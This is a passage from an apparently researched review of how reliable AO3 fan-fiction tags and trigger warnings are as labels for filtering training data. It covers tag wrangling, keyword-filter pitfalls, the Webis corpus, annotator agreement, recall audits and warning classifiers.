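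Evidence on how well wranglers preserve meaning is limited. Price collected tags that appear alongside one romantic couple from the X-Men comics, sorted them into types, and compared the mix of types before and after wranglers merged the tags. The mix hardly changed, which Price takes as a sign that the wranglers mostly understood what authors meant. This is a weak test, because a wrongly linked tag can still be of the right type. Price also found a minority of cases where wranglers had made errors. For example, they had linked "loroki", a name for a romance between the characters Loki and Storm, to the general tag "Marvel", which loses the couple.

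Price also reports that wranglers had processed 63% of the tags. This figure seems to be the share of distinct tags left after merging (2,752 out of 4,368) rather than the share that volunteers had dealt with.

### What authors use tags for

Many additional tags don't describe the story. Gursoy, Wickett and Feinberg (2018), in *Understanding tag functions in a moderated, user-generated metadata ecosystem*, collected the tags of nearly 25,000 works from three video-game fandoms and closely read about 800 tags from each fandom. They call a tag declarative if it names something in the story, its genre or its relation to the original game, and expressive if the writer uses it to chat to the reader or comment on the work. Declarative tags made up 93% of the additional tags they read for *Mass Effect*, 84% for *The Legend of Zelda* and 77% for *Overwatch*. They wanted to identify kinds of tag,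 not estimate how common each kind is, so these shares are only a rough guide.

Price's scheme is finer and treats content warnings as one kind of description among many. Taken together, the two studies show authors using tags in at least four ways that matter to a filter:

- They describe the content, as with "rape/non-con" or "Human Experimentation".
- They comment on the story or on their own writing, as with "I have no idea what I'm talking about".
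- They joke. One author's "i make jokes" is now a synonym of the canonical tag "Jokes", so even a chatty remark can end up in a group that looks like a description.
- They advertise, for example with a teaser about what a character is about to do, or with the name of a fan event for which they wrote the story.

One tag can serve several of these purposes. Price points out that authors want as many readers as possible, and a tag for a popular theme both describes the story and attracts people who search for that theme. An author may therefore tag a theme that appears only briefly.

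A tag can also change the meaning of the tags next to it. In one set that Gursoy and colleagues quote, "Alternate Universe – Zombies" comes just before "sort of not really". Later in the set, the author states the moral of the story and then takes it back in the next tag. A program that reads each tag separately would record a zombie story and miss the correction. A developer should therefore keep the tags in their original order, and anyone checking a sample should see the whole set.

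### What happens to a keyword filter

The simplest way to filter by tag is to search for a word. For example, a developer who wants to remove stories that show abuse could drop every work with a tag that contains the letters "abuse". The table shows how this filter handles some difficult tags.

| Tag | Does the search match? | What the author probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Past Abuse | Yes | The abuse happened before the story, though flashbacks may show it |
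| Implied/Referenced Abuse | Yes | The story hints at abuse or mentions it |
| Discussion of abuse | Yes | Characters talk about abuse, perhaps at length |
| No abuse | Yes | The story contains none |
| Abuse of commas | Yes | A joke about the author's punctuation |
| Abusive John | No | A character called John is abusive |
| Dead Dove: Do Not Eat | No | The story is probably dark, but the tag doesn't give the subject |

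The search works well enough on plain tags such as "Child Abuse", but its result isn't clearly right for any of these seven. It removes the harmless stories tagged "No abuse" and "Abuse of commas", and keeps the one about John. For "Past Abuse", "Implied/Referenced Abuse" and "Discussion of abuse", the right choice depends on what the developer wants to prevent. A story in which an adult talks to a therapist about childhood abuse may be fine for training a model that writes for adults, but not one that writes bedtime stories.

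More rules help only up to a point. Searching for "abus" would catch "Abusive John", but also more joke tags. A rule that ignores any tag containing "no" or "not" would correctly skip "No abuse", but authors often hedge. For example, Nelson and Watson found the tag "this is not netorare but it's also not not netorare" (netorare is a genre about infidelity). AO3's guidelines treat a "prohibited" emoji followed by "Romance" as a synonym of "No Romance", so software that strips out emoji before searching would reverse the tag's meaning.

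The tag "Dead Dove: Do Not Eat" comes from the television comedy *Arrested Development*, in which a character opens a bag with this label and finds a dead dove. According to a fan interviewed for USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Dead Dove*, the correct use is to tell readers to take a story's other tags literally, often when the content is upsetting. If the other tags are "Abuse" and "Torture", "Dead Dove" makes it more likely that the story shows them. But Fanlore's *Dead Dove*, from a wiki about fan culture, quotes a fan who discussed the tag with three others and found that all four interpreted it differently. Another fan had first seen it next to the opt-out label, where it meant that the story was dark but a specific warning would spoil the suspense. In that case the tag may be the only sign of dark content, and a keyword list of themes would miss it.

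AO3's links handle some of these qualifiers better than a keyword search. The guidelines use character death as their model. "Past Character Death" and "Implied/Referenced Character Death" are separate narrower tags under "Character Death", and "Off-Screen Character Death" is a synonym of the second. When a tag has several qualifiers, wranglers rank them in a fixed order. "Past" outranks "implied", so "References to Past Character Death" becomes a synonym of "Past Character Death". A developer could use this structure to remove stories that show a death while keeping those that only refer to a past one. The developer would have to decide separately about stories tagged "Temporary Character Death", because AO3 deliberately keeps that tag outside the "Character Death" group.

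However, wranglers usually give a qualified version of a tag its own canonical tag only after about 20 uses, and until then they link it to the plain theme. For example, AO3 lists "implied post-traumatic stress disorder" as a synonym of the tag for the disorder itself. For rarer themes, "past" and "implied" may therefore appear only in the author's original wording. It would probably be best to use the links to find the theme and the original wording to find the qualifier, and to store the two separately.

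### From free tags to 36 warnings

Wiegmann and colleagues built the Webis Trigger Warning Corpus, the largest attempt to turn AO3's additional tags into usable categories. They downloaded every public work posted up to 9 August 2021, about 7.9 million works containing 58 billion words. Their authors had used additional tags 53 million times, in 9.7 million different wordings. Wiegmann and colleagues also downloaded each tag's page, which lists its links to other tags, and used these pages to reconstruct the relevant part of AO3's tag network.

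Wiegmann and colleagues took their categories from outside AO3, using advice that eight universities, including Cambridge, Michigan and Toronto, had published on warning students about distressing material. They merged the universities' lists and dropped any idea that appeared in only one. This left 29 specific warnings, such as kidnapping, child abuse and self-harm, in seven groups: aggression, abuse, discrimination, mental health, sex, pregnancy and medical subjects. Each group also has an "other" category for related content, which brings the total to 36.

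They then assigned tags to these categories in two stages. In the first, two people separately labelled the 2,000 most common tags, which account for 52% of all tag uses. After they discussed every disagreement and rewrote their rules, one of them labelled all the tags again. About 31% of these tags were warnings.

The second stage used the wranglers' links to label less common tags:

1. A program grouped each canonical tag with its synonyms.
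2. It picked out the canonical tags that had no broader tag above them and belonged to "No Fandom", which left about 5,000 candidates.
3. The researchers read the candidates and kept those that were warnings, such as "Abuse".
4. They followed the links down from each of these to its narrower tags. Where a narrower tag didn't fit the category, they cut the link and gave it a different one.
5. Every remaining tag in the group, synonyms included, received the category of the tag at the top.

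The tag "Warning: Sexual abuse" can therefore get a category even though nobody on the team has read that exact phrase. When the two stages disagreed, the hand label took priority.

Some of the labelling rules affect what a filter would catch. Sexual abuse of children counts as child abuse and not as sexual abuse, so a developer has to use both categories to cover all sexual violence. Grief counts as a mental health subject even when it implies a death. Weapons alone don't count as violence. Wiegmann and colleagues also discarded general tags such as "Disturbing Themes", and familiar story types such as "whump", in which a character suffers at length. "Dead Dove: Do Not Eat" would presumably be discarded too, since it gives no subject. The categories do mostly include past events. The suicide category includes thoughts of suicide and the aftermath, and the kidnapping category includes its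 consequences, so a story can have either label without showing the event.

### How accurate and complete the categories are

Wiegmann and colleagues checked the second stage against hand labels. The two agreed on 94% of the 2,000 most common tags, and on 96% of a separate sample of 1,000 tags ranked between 10,000th and 11,000th. With only the seven broad groups, the figures were 95% and 96%. Most tags aren't warnings, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Only about 15% of the tags in the separate sample were warnings, so a program that never assigned one would have agreed with the hand labels about 85% of the time. Both samples also consist of fairly common tags. The main limitation is that no one read the stories to see whether the tags were true, so the comparison tests only whether the program understood them.

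The method could classify 77% of tag uses, either as a warning or as something else, but only about 20% of distinct tags. A few popular tags make up most of the uses, while the unclassified tags have fewer than two uses each on average. Wiegmann and colleagues write that the method will miss tags that occur only once, which they put at 89.9% of distinct tags. It can't have missed all of them, because it would then have classified at most 10.1% of distinct tags, about half of what it did classify. Wranglers probably link many one-off wordings to existing canonical tags. AO3's rule of three doesn't prevent this, because it applies to new canonical tags, not to their synonyms.

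The 77% figure also overstates how many explicit warnings are linked. Wiegmann and colleagues looked at tags that contain a marker such as "tw:" (trigger warning). The method assigned a category to only 56% of the 62,316 uses of these tags. Their figures imply that wranglers had linked about 65% of these uses, compared with 77% of all tag uses. Authors who write a warning in their own words may be more likely to use a phrase nobody else has used, or to put two themes in one tag. Some of the failures are harmless, because authors also "warn" for politics or for fluff (sweet, undemanding romance). But a developer who uses these categories should also search the unlinked tags for "warning", "tw" and "cw", and have someone read a sample of the results.

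Wiegmann and colleagues say in their introduction that about half of works have a warning, but the counts in their table of statistics come to about 40%. The table lists 2.8 million works with at least one of the specific warnings, 281,000 more with only an "other" category, and 4.7 million with none. The higher figure may also include archive warnings, which the 36 categories don't draw on, but the researchers don't explain the difference. For additional tags alone, 40% is the better figure because it comes from the classification itself.

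The 40% figure covers categories such as consensual sex, pregnancy and surgery, so it isn't the share of works with harmful themes. Wiegmann and colleagues selected about 1.09 million English works from the full corpus for experiments with classifiers, and 56% of those carry the pornography label. A developer who removed every work with any of the 36 warnings would lose a lot of ordinary romance. In most categories, the label on a typical work depends on a single tag, so one careless tag or wrong link can change it.

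In selecting the 1.09 million works, Wiegmann and colleagues left out those with fewer than three tags, those that were very long or very short, those with few readers, and those with more than a tenth of their tags unclassified. They also left out every work without a warning, so the set can't be used to estimate how often stories without a warning contain abuse, which is what a developer most needs to know before treating them as safe.

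### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The corpus reflects AO3's links as of 2021, and wranglers have changed many of them since. Most of the changes that matter to a filter involve "No Fandom" tags, because general themes such as abuse and suicide belong there. According to Fanlore's *No Fandom Freeform*, this group had more than 13,400 canonical tags in January 2025. A new one usually needs a special review by the wrangling committee.

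That month, AO3's *Spotlight on Tag Wrangling* (2025) announced a large set of changes. "Degradation" became a broad tag with five narrower ones, including "Consensual Degradation" and "Non-Consensual Degradation", so readers can now exclude all of them or only some. By August, according to later posts in AO3's *Spotlight on Tag Wrangling* series (2025), the committee had adopted a quicker process, handling straightforward tags first and leaving more complex topics for later. This could delay the tags a developer needs most, since consent and abuse are complex topics. Still, in 2026 AO3 announced new canonical tags that included "Sexual Trauma" and "Implied/Referenced Suicide Attempts".

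The same batch included "All Characters Are Adults". AO3's rules treat characters as adults unless the work indicates otherwise. The new tag may help with this difficulty by giving authors a standard way to say that everyone in a story is an adult. It is still only the author's claim, so a developer could accept it as evidence but not as proof. Most older stories about adults will lack the tag, so its absence doesn't show that a story involves minors.

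A new canonical tag is incomplete at first because wranglers have to find and link the existing variants by hand. In late 2025, AO3 asked users to wait at least two months before reporting a missing link, and in the 2026 post it asked them to wait at least three. The OTW reported that volunteers wrangled more than 600,000 tags in October 2025, or over 1,380 each, which implies a team of roughly 435, up from about 160 in 2012. Many of those tags probably gained no synonym link. AO3 explained in 2012 that most new additional tags are one-off remarks that a wrangler only has to check off a list.

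A developer should store authors' original tags with the date of collection, and download the current links between tags before each training run. A list of canonical tags from 2021 would not contain "Sexual Trauma", even though some authors had probably already used the phrase. But new links can't recover a distinction that authors never made. Until 2025, "Sex Change" was a canonical tag that authors used both for medical transition and for stories in which someone forces a change of sex on a character. AO3 made it a synonym of the neutral "Changes to Gender or Sex" and created a separate tag for forced transition. Authors can now specify which they mean, but an old story tagged "Sex Change" remains ambiguous unless its author updates the tag or someone reads the story.

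## How consistently people apply warnings

A developer can learn what a tag means from the wranglers' links, but not whether authors put it on the right stories. Precision and recall measure that, and both depend on agreement, meaning whether different people would put the warning on the same story. Suppose a father slaps his son once in a long adventure story. One author would tag it "Child Abuse", and another wouldn't think of it. If people often disagree about such cases, precision and recall will vary with who decides which stories contain abuse. There is fairly good published evidence on agreement, indirect evidence on precision and almost none on recall.

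### What the words in labelled stories show

In *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, a master's thesis at Leipzig University, Heineking (2024) tested whether stories with abuse tags use the words a reader would expect. The texts came from the Webis corpus, which has nearly three million chapters with a tag related to abuse. Heineking sorted the 5,654 different tags by hand and picked out about 50,000 chapters tagged for emotional abuse, 125,000 for physical abuse and 107,000 for sexual abuse. Heineking then compared each group with the remaining chapters with abuse tags, roughly 2.8 million.

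Heineking also drew up a list of expected words for each kind of abuse, starting from the signs of abuse described by two social-care bodies, one in Washington State and one in Britain, and adding synonyms from a thesaurus and GPT-4. The list for physical abuse includes "bruise" and "beating". For each word, Heineking ranked all the chapters by how often they use it relative to their length, then used a statistical test, the Mann-Whitney U test, to check whether the tagged chapters ranked higher than chance would explain. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false positives, Heineking tightened the threshold in proportion to the number of words.

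| Tagged for | Expected words found in the texts | Significantly more frequent | Significantly less frequent | Average increase in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional abuse | 343 | 190 (55%) | 1 | 20% |
| Physical abuse | 346 | 130 (38%) | 20 | 9% |
| Sexual abuse | 232 | 124 (53%) | 7 | 22% |

The last column comes from the thesis's second measure, the log ratio, which is the base-2 logarithm of a word's frequency in the tagged chapters divided by its frequency in the comparison group. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 means twice as frequent. The averages were 0.26, 0.13 and 0.29, which are small but clearly different from zero. Heineking reports effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.34, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The means and standard deviations in the thesis imply somewhat higher values, between 0.25 and 0.46. Here d measures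 how consistently the words on a list lean in one direction, not how easily someone could tell a tagged chapter from an untagged one.

For some words, the differences were much larger than the averages. The verb "rape" was about three times as frequent in chapters tagged for sexual abuse, and "gaslighting" about 15 times as frequent in those tagged for emotional abuse. As Heineking points out, though, a story that uses the word "gaslighting" is probably discussing the behaviour. One that shows a character making another doubt their own memory may never use the word. "Bind", "capture" and "spank" were expected to be more frequent in chapters tagged for physical abuse, but they were less frequent there than in the comparison group, perhaps because they also suit adventure plots and consensual sex.

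Two features of the design probably make the differences look smaller than they are. The comparison chapters also have abuse tags, and many no doubt contain beatings or assaults tagged only as "Abuse". AO3's tags also apply to a whole work, so a chapter counts as tagged even if the abuse happens in a different chapter. About three-quarters of the corpus's 7.8 million works have a single chapter, but most of its 21.8 million chapters belong to longer works.

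In *Trigger Warnings Are Grounded in a Shared Vocabulary*, Heineking, Wiegmann and colleagues (2026) report the same overall result for the same three kinds of abuse. They also caution that a word can be frequent in texts with a warning even if its meaning is unrelated to the warning. Heineking had met this problem in a pilot for the thesis, where searching for typical words without a fixed list mostly turned up noise, such as character and place names from particular fandoms.

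The results show that authors who don't coordinate with each other use these tags in broadly similar ways, so the tags are informative. The results don't include a figure for precision. An average increase of 20% could mean that every tagged chapter uses the words slightly more often, or that one chapter in ten uses them three times as often and the rest use them no more than usual. Someone would have to read the chapters to find out which. *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction (2022)* reports that a number of AO3 authors rated their stories incorrectly, but a rating concerns the right age group for a story, so an incorrect rating doesn't show that a theme is missing.

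The tests are even weaker evidence about recall, because they leave out stories without abuse tags. If authors tagged only a random one in ten of the stories that contain sexual abuse, the tagged chapters would use the same words at the same rates as if authors had tagged nine in ten, and the test would give much the same result.

### Whether "mentioned" and "graphic" mean what they say

Authors often qualify a warning, as in "Mention of Emotional Abuse". Heineking tested 13 kinds of qualifier by checking whether the expected words became more or less frequent when a tag contained one. Only three of the 13 had the same effect for all three kinds of abuse.

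"Mention" had the best support, with more than 10,000 chapters in total. The expected words were clearly less frequent in these chapters than in the category as a whole, with effect sizes between −0.40 and −0.68. This supports handling such stories separately, although a lower frequency doesn't prove that a story never shows the abuse. "Graphic" went the other way, at 0.40 for physical and 0.35 for sexual abuse. (The figure for emotional abuse was higher still, but it rests on three chapters.)

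The third result contradicted Heineking's expectation that tags containing "trigger warning", "CW" or similar would mark more intense stories. The expected words were less frequent in stories with these tags, with effect sizes of about −0.3. Heineking suggests that authors use the prefix to separate a warning from their tags about characters and plot, rather than to stress how bad the content is. So a developer would probably be wrong to treat "CW: Sexual Abuse" as more serious than plain "Sexual Abuse".

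The other qualifiers are less dependable. "Implied" clearly lowered the frequency only for sexual abuse, and "a little", "brief" and "mild" only for physical abuse. "Non-graphic" lowered it for none of the three. Many of these groups are small, so some real effects may have gone unnoticed. Until someone reads a sample of the stories, a developer has no good reason to trust "non-graphic" as a sign that a story is mild.

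### Where people draw the line

The best evidence on agreement comes from *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, 2024). The study had three people judge whether each of 4,135 five-sentence passages from the Webis corpus needed a particular warning. The eight warnings were violence, death, war, abduction, racism, homophobia, misogyny and ableism (prejudice against disabled people).

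Most passages in a long story contain nothing disturbing, so Wiegmann and colleagues used lists of keywords to find passages that might. They asked seven annotators to imagine someone who had suffered from the subject and wanted a warning before reading about it. The instructions included a definition and two examples, one that needed the warning and one that didn't. The annotators worked without deadlines and met the researchers every week to discuss unclear cases, so haste and confusion explain little of the disagreement.

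The three annotators all said no to 54% of the passages. One of them said yes to 23%, two said yes to 15%, and all three said yes to only 9%. Wiegmann and colleagues summarise the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, as with Cohen's kappa. The annotators split two to one on 1,548 of the 4,135 passages. In each split, two of the three pairs disagree, so across all passages an average pair disagreed 25% of the time. About 26% of all votes were yes. If annotators had voted yes at random at that rate, a pair would have disagreed on 2 × 0.26 × 0.74, or about 38%, of the passages. The observed disagreement is roughly 65% of that, so alpha is 1 − 0.65, or 0.35.

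Two annotators agreed on three passages out of four, but much of that agreement arose because most answers were no. Alpha ranged from 0.22 for the war warning to 0.52 for the racism warning. Wiegmann and colleagues call 0.35 the mean, but it is the value for all the passages together, and a plain average of the eight figures is 0.31. One annotator for racism disagreed so systematically with the other two that someone else redid the work, which raised the alpha for that warning. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they treat labels as settled, but values as low as these are normal for judgments about offensive or hateful language.

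Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators. One flagged 9% of the violence passages while the other two each flagged 25%, and one flagged 47% of the abduction passages while the others flagged 20%. The rest comes from the texts. All three annotators usually flagged passages with heavy slurs or very graphic descriptions. They disagreed about fantasy and science fiction settings, background or implied references, and passages that seemed to belong under a different warning. None of them thought a passage in which a medical student has to pay his tuition with a cadaver needed a warning for death. Two of the three flagged a passage about diseased cannibals in a ruined mining town.

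The measured quality of AO3's labels depends heavily on how many annotators must agree that a passage needs a warning. If one vote is enough, 46% of these passages need a warning, compared with 23% under a majority rule and 9% under a unanimous rule. An author who warned for exactly the 353 passages that all three annotators flagged would have a recall of 100% by the unanimous standard, 37% by the majority standard and 19% by the one-vote standard. A developer therefore has to choose a standard before measuring how good the labels are. One vote is probably the right threshold for bedtime stories, while two or three may be more sensible for adult horror.

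These figures don't transfer directly to authors on AO3. An author knows the whole story, whereas the annotators saw fewer than a hundred words of it, and context would have settled some of their doubts. But the annotators also had a written definition and weekly discussions, which authors adding free tags don't have. The criterion for the archive's graphic violence warning is also narrower than whether a vulnerable reader would want a warning, so authors may agree on it more often. Nobody seems to have given the same complete stories to several AO3 authors and compared the warnings they chose.

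### Whether stricter guidelines help

Researchers distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own opinion, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they apply a rule whether or not they agree with it. Heineking describes an experiment by Röttger and colleagues (2022), who split 60 people into three groups and asked them whether 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Agreement (measured with Fleiss' kappa, which works much like alpha) was 0.20 in the group that gave opinions and 0.78 in the group that applied a detailed list of criteria. It was only 0.15 in the third group, which got a short list of examples without the instruction to set opinions aside.

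Heineking tried the same idea on fan fiction, but with simulated annotators. The language model Flan-T5 simulated ten people who differed in gender, race, education, age and politics, and judged 10,000 passages for each of the three kinds of abuse. In the descriptive prompt, Heineking asked the model to imagine having experienced abuse and say whether the passage brought that to mind. In the prescriptive prompt, Heineking asked whether the passage contained acts or consequences of, say, physical abuse, and listed examples such as hitting and unlawful restraint. With the prescriptive prompt, average agreement between pairs of simulated people (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.55 to 0.86 for emotional abuse, from 0.56 to 0.94 for physical abuse and from 0.60 to 0.92 for sexual abuse. Simply naming the kind of abuse in the descriptive prompt produced about two-fifths to four-fifths of the gain.

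This is weak evidence about people because all ten annotators were the same model given different descriptions. Heineking cites earlier work in which such descriptions mostly failed to reproduce the answers of real people who fitted them. The prescriptive prompt also left out the instruction to imagine a history of abuse, so the personas had less to disagree about. The Twitter experiment is better evidence that guidelines work, though it used short posts rather than stories.

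The simulation is more useful for showing what strict rules can miss. The examples for sexual abuse mentioned rape, assault and inappropriate touching, but not consent. In one passage, a narrator says that a man pressed her down on a bed and did things to her without consent. Five of the ten simulated people flagged it under the loosest prompt and none did under the strict one, so high agreement can mean that everyone is making the same mistake. For sexual abuse as a whole, the share of passages that nobody flagged rose from 46% when the prompt only named the category to 77% when it added the list of examples.

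*TWEDDIT* (Bandela, Parthasarathy and Garg, 2026) reports how closely two of its authors agreed when labelling 500 Reddit posts about sexual violence, miscarriage and abortion. They used written definitions of seven broad categories and settled their disagreements after each round. In the three rounds with reported figures, their kappa for abuse was between 0.92 and 0.98, and most of the other values were above 0.73. The task was easier than judging fan fiction because the posts are direct accounts of real events, and the annotators read each one in full and had written the definitions themselves. Even so, the result suggests that people can agree on whether a text contains abuse when the question is factual and they can read the whole text.

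### Warnings that users vote on

Does the Dog Die is a website where users vote on whether a film, book or other work contains things people may want to avoid, such as a parent's death or a hospital scene. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) matched the site's votes to 32,604 films and 137 warnings. They counted a warning as a clear yes if at least 75% of the votes were yes, a clear no if at least 75% were no, and unclear otherwise.

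The votes gave a clear yes for 155,852 film-and-warning pairs, a clear no for 761,303, and an unclear result for only 36,080, or about 4% of the pairs that had any votes. Voters therefore seem to agree far more than the annotators of fan fiction did. This is probably partly because voters answered factual questions such as "does a parent die?", while the annotators had to judge whether a work needed a warning. But pairs with very few votes make agreement look higher than it is, because a single vote is always unanimous.

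The 3.5 million pairs with no votes, 79% of the total, matter more. Even on a site that exists only for warnings, users leave most questions unanswered. But the site records these gaps, so a developer can distinguish a "no" from a missing answer. On AO3, by contrast, a missing kidnapping tag could mean that the story has no kidnapping or that nobody tagged it.

In the second half of their work, Kovacs and colleagues treat every missing warning as a clear no. This part covers 306,111 AO3 works and the 36 warning categories of the Webis corpus. Authors had supplied about 580,000 warnings, so the warning is counted as absent in the other 10.4 million pairs of work and warning, although no reader has confirmed this for any of them. This shortcut may be acceptable for a study of recommendations. A developer who treats untagged stories as free of a theme makes the same assumption, with worse consequences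 if it is wrong.

### How many warnings are missing

Nobody appears to have published an audit in which people read AO3 works that lack a warning and count how many should have had one. In one of the closest studies, Wolska and colleagues needed examples of non-violent stories, so they chose works marked No Archive Warnings Apply whose other tags rarely occur on violent works. This is a sensible way to get clear examples, but a sample chosen by its labels can't be used to check whether those labels are accurate. In the 2023 paper on the Webis corpus, Wiegmann and colleagues describe the works without warnings as a gap that neither moderators nor readers seem willing or able to fill. But many of those works presumably need no warning, so their number is little help in estimating how often a needed warning is missing.

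Bandela and colleagues found that only 5.3% of posters added a trigger warning on Reddit support forums for sexual violence, abortion and miscarriage, where warnings are optional. Nearly every post on these forums concerns a distressing experience, so this figure is close to a recall rate. It is probably a poor estimate for AO3. Readers of r/sexualassault already know what the posts are about, so a warning adds little, while AO3 makes every author fill in the warning field and its users expect tags. But tagging on AO3 is as voluntary as on Reddit for suicide, self-harm and everything else outside the four archive warnings.

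Recall probably also varies between fandoms, though there is little evidence of how much. In *Developing a working taxonomy for pan-fandom information behavior comparison*, Hill (2024) sorted 10,221 tags from 1,000 works about a couple in the television series *Stargate SG-1* and compared them with Price's tags for the X-Men couple. Warnings made up a larger share of the *Stargate* tags. Hill says the results can't be generalised, partly because the two researchers didn't count the same things as warnings. Hill first included tags about drug use and explicit sex, then concluded that Price had counted only the official archive warnings, and sorted the tags again.

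Another, simpler explanation is the number of tags per work. Hill estimates that Price's tags came from about 285 works, or about 29 tags per work, compared with 10 for *Stargate*. If both counts include the compulsory archive warning label, that label alone makes up about 10% of the *Stargate* tags and 3.5% of Price's, even if authors in both fandoms warn equally often. A fair comparison would use the share of works with a given theme that carry a warning for it, which again requires someone to read the works.

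Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. AO3 suggests canonical tags while an author types, as Hill notes, so when wranglers make a phrase canonical, more authors may start to use it. A theme can then seem to become more common even though the stories haven't changed. Bestard Lorigados (2022), in *Fan-Fiction and AO3 Free-Form Tagging Practice*, used archived AO3 pages to follow the tags under "Disability" from 2013 to 2022 and see which ones wranglers had added, merged or removed. The same work would be worth doing for abuse and violence, but nobody seems to have done it.

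### What an audit would involve

An audit of recall would have to work roughly as follows:

1. The developer writes a prescriptive definition of the theme, such as "an adult hits a child, and the scene takes place in the text". People test it on a few dozen stories and correct it before the audit starts.
2. The developer divides the works into those with a label for the theme, those with only the opt-out label, and those with neither, then draws a random sample from each group. The opt-out works need their own group because AO3 accepts that label in place of any specific warning.
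3. Two people read each sampled work in full without seeing its tags, warnings or author's notes, which could influence them. A third person settles disagreements.
4. The developer multiplies the share of works with the theme in each sample by the size of the group, and calculates recall from the totals.

Readers should also record whether the theme appears in a scene or is only mentioned. This helps the developer tell which of the missed works are authors' errors, because a story can follow AO3's rules and still contain something the developer wants to keep out.

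The table shows an invented example with 100,000 works.

| Group | Works | Works read | Share with the theme | Estimated works with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the theme | 5,000 | 400 | 90% | 4,500 |
| Opt-out label only | 25,000 | 1,000 | 8% | 2,000 |
| Neither | 70,000 | 3,000 | 1% | 700 |

Precision here is 90%, and recall for the specific label is 4,500 out of 7,200, or 62.5%. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 58% to 67%. Dropping the opt-out works as well would catch 90% of the works with the theme, but would also remove 23,000 works without it.

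The developer has to do most of the reading in the last group, which contains many works but few with the theme. If the developer read only 300 of these and found three with the theme, the true share could be from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 150 to 2,000 works. To compare fandoms or periods with the same accuracy, the developer would need samples of this size from each.

Works in the Webis corpus average about 7,300 words, so auditing 4,400 of them means reading about 32 million words. At 250 words a minute, that would take each of the audit's two readers more than 2,100 hours. Readers can stop once they find the theme, but that saves little time in a group where 99% of works don't contain it. Half of all works are shorter than about 3,100 words, and auditing only short works would take far less time. But it would probably overestimate recall, because a long novel has more room for a single scene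 that its author didn't think to tag.

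## Using classifiers to find missing warnings

An audit estimates how many warnings are missing, but it finds only the unlabelled works in its sample. To look for the rest, a developer can train a classifier (a program that sorts texts into groups) on works with warnings and then run it on works without them. Researchers have trained several such classifiers on AO3's labels, and these recognise explicit sex well but most kinds of abuse poorly. Nobody appears to have published a check in which people read the unlabelled works a classifier flagged to see whether they needed warnings.

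### A detector for graphic violence

The first of these classifiers covered only AO3's graphic violence warning. In the 2023 version of their paper, Wolska and colleagues drew 10,000 works with the warning and 10,000 marked No Archive Warnings Apply, then trained on 90% and tested on the other 10%. They did this three times, with random works, popular works and works with at least ten tags. They used the last group because authors who tag thoroughly may also warn more reliably.

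They report F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of flagged works that carry the author's warning, and recall is the share of works with the warning that the classifier flags. Both therefore measure agreement with authors, who may be wrong. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either is low. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, for example, F1 is 0.18.

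A support vector machine (SVM), an older method, got the best results using only which words and word pairs occur in a work. Its F1 was between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the sample. Longformer, a neural language model that can process 4,096 tokens at a time, scored about 0.85, and BERT, which is limited to 512 tokens, scored about 0.79. The two neural models processed only the beginning of long works, but they usually beat the SVM on works short enough to fit.

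Words like "blood", "dead", "kill" and "screams" counted most towards violence, while "kiss" counted most against it. In the random sample, the first word tied to a particular fandom, "hannibal", ranked 84th. The SVM had therefore mostly learned the vocabulary of violence rather than which fandoms are violent. The length of the works may also have helped it. The median violent work in the random sample had 6,773 words and the median non-violent one 1,869, and a longer work is more likely to contain the word "blood", whatever it is about. The difference in length was greatest among popular works, where the SVM also scored highest. Wolska and colleagues did not test this explanation.

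Half of the works in each test were violent, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be on the whole archive. The SVM's results on the random sample (precision 0.860, recall 0.868) imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the non-violent works. If 2% of the works without a warning are graphically violent, a classifier with these error rates would flag about 16% of all works without a warning, and only one in nine of the flagged works would be violent. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer works but miss more violent ones.

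### From one warning to 36

In their 2023 paper on the Webis corpus, Wiegmann and colleagues tried to predict all 36 warning categories at once, using the 1.09 million works they had selected. The best of their four classifiers was XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It reached a micro-F1 of 0.52, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all the labels, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, was only 0.30.

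XGBoost scored 0.88 for pornography, by far the most common label, but only 0.39 for sexual abuse, 0.36 for kidnapping, 0.26 for general abuse and 0.25 for child abuse. It scored 0.06 for ableism and zero for body-shaming. Predicting only the seven broad groups raised the micro-F1 to 0.66, but a developer who wants to remove sexual abuse and keep insults can't separate them using a group that covers both.

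The F1 score for violence was 0.33, far below the earlier detector's 0.86 or more. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of works with the violence label, about one in seven instead of one in two. With the smaller share, the earlier SVM's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.64. The rest of the drop probably comes from a vaguer label and a harder comparison. Violence here includes slapping and vandalism as well as torture, and the works without the label all carry some other warning, so many of them are also dark.

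For the same reason, the scores don't measure how often the classifiers would wrongly flag a story that has no warning because it needs none. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to find missing warnings.

A competition in the same year had the same gap. PAN, a series of workshops on analysing texts by computer, asked teams to predict 32 warnings on AO3 works of 50 to 6,000 words. *Overview of PAN 2023* (Bevendorff, Borrego-Obrador and colleagues, 2023) reports that six teams took part, using 341,246 works that all had at least one warning. The two best systems reached macro-F1 scores of 0.352 and 0.350, against 0.301 for the organisers' simple XGBoost baseline. Their micro-F1 scores were 0.74 and 0.75. These are much higher than the earlier 0.52 but not directly comparable with it, because the works were shorter, the labels were different, and pornography was about ten times as common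 as any other label.

The second-placed system used only the first and last 505 words of each work, about half of a typical one. It did almost as well as the winner, which processed the whole text in overlapping pieces. This suggests that such classifiers rely heavily on a story's general character, which may be enough to recognise a horror story but not to find one assault in the middle of a romance.

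### What a low score can mean

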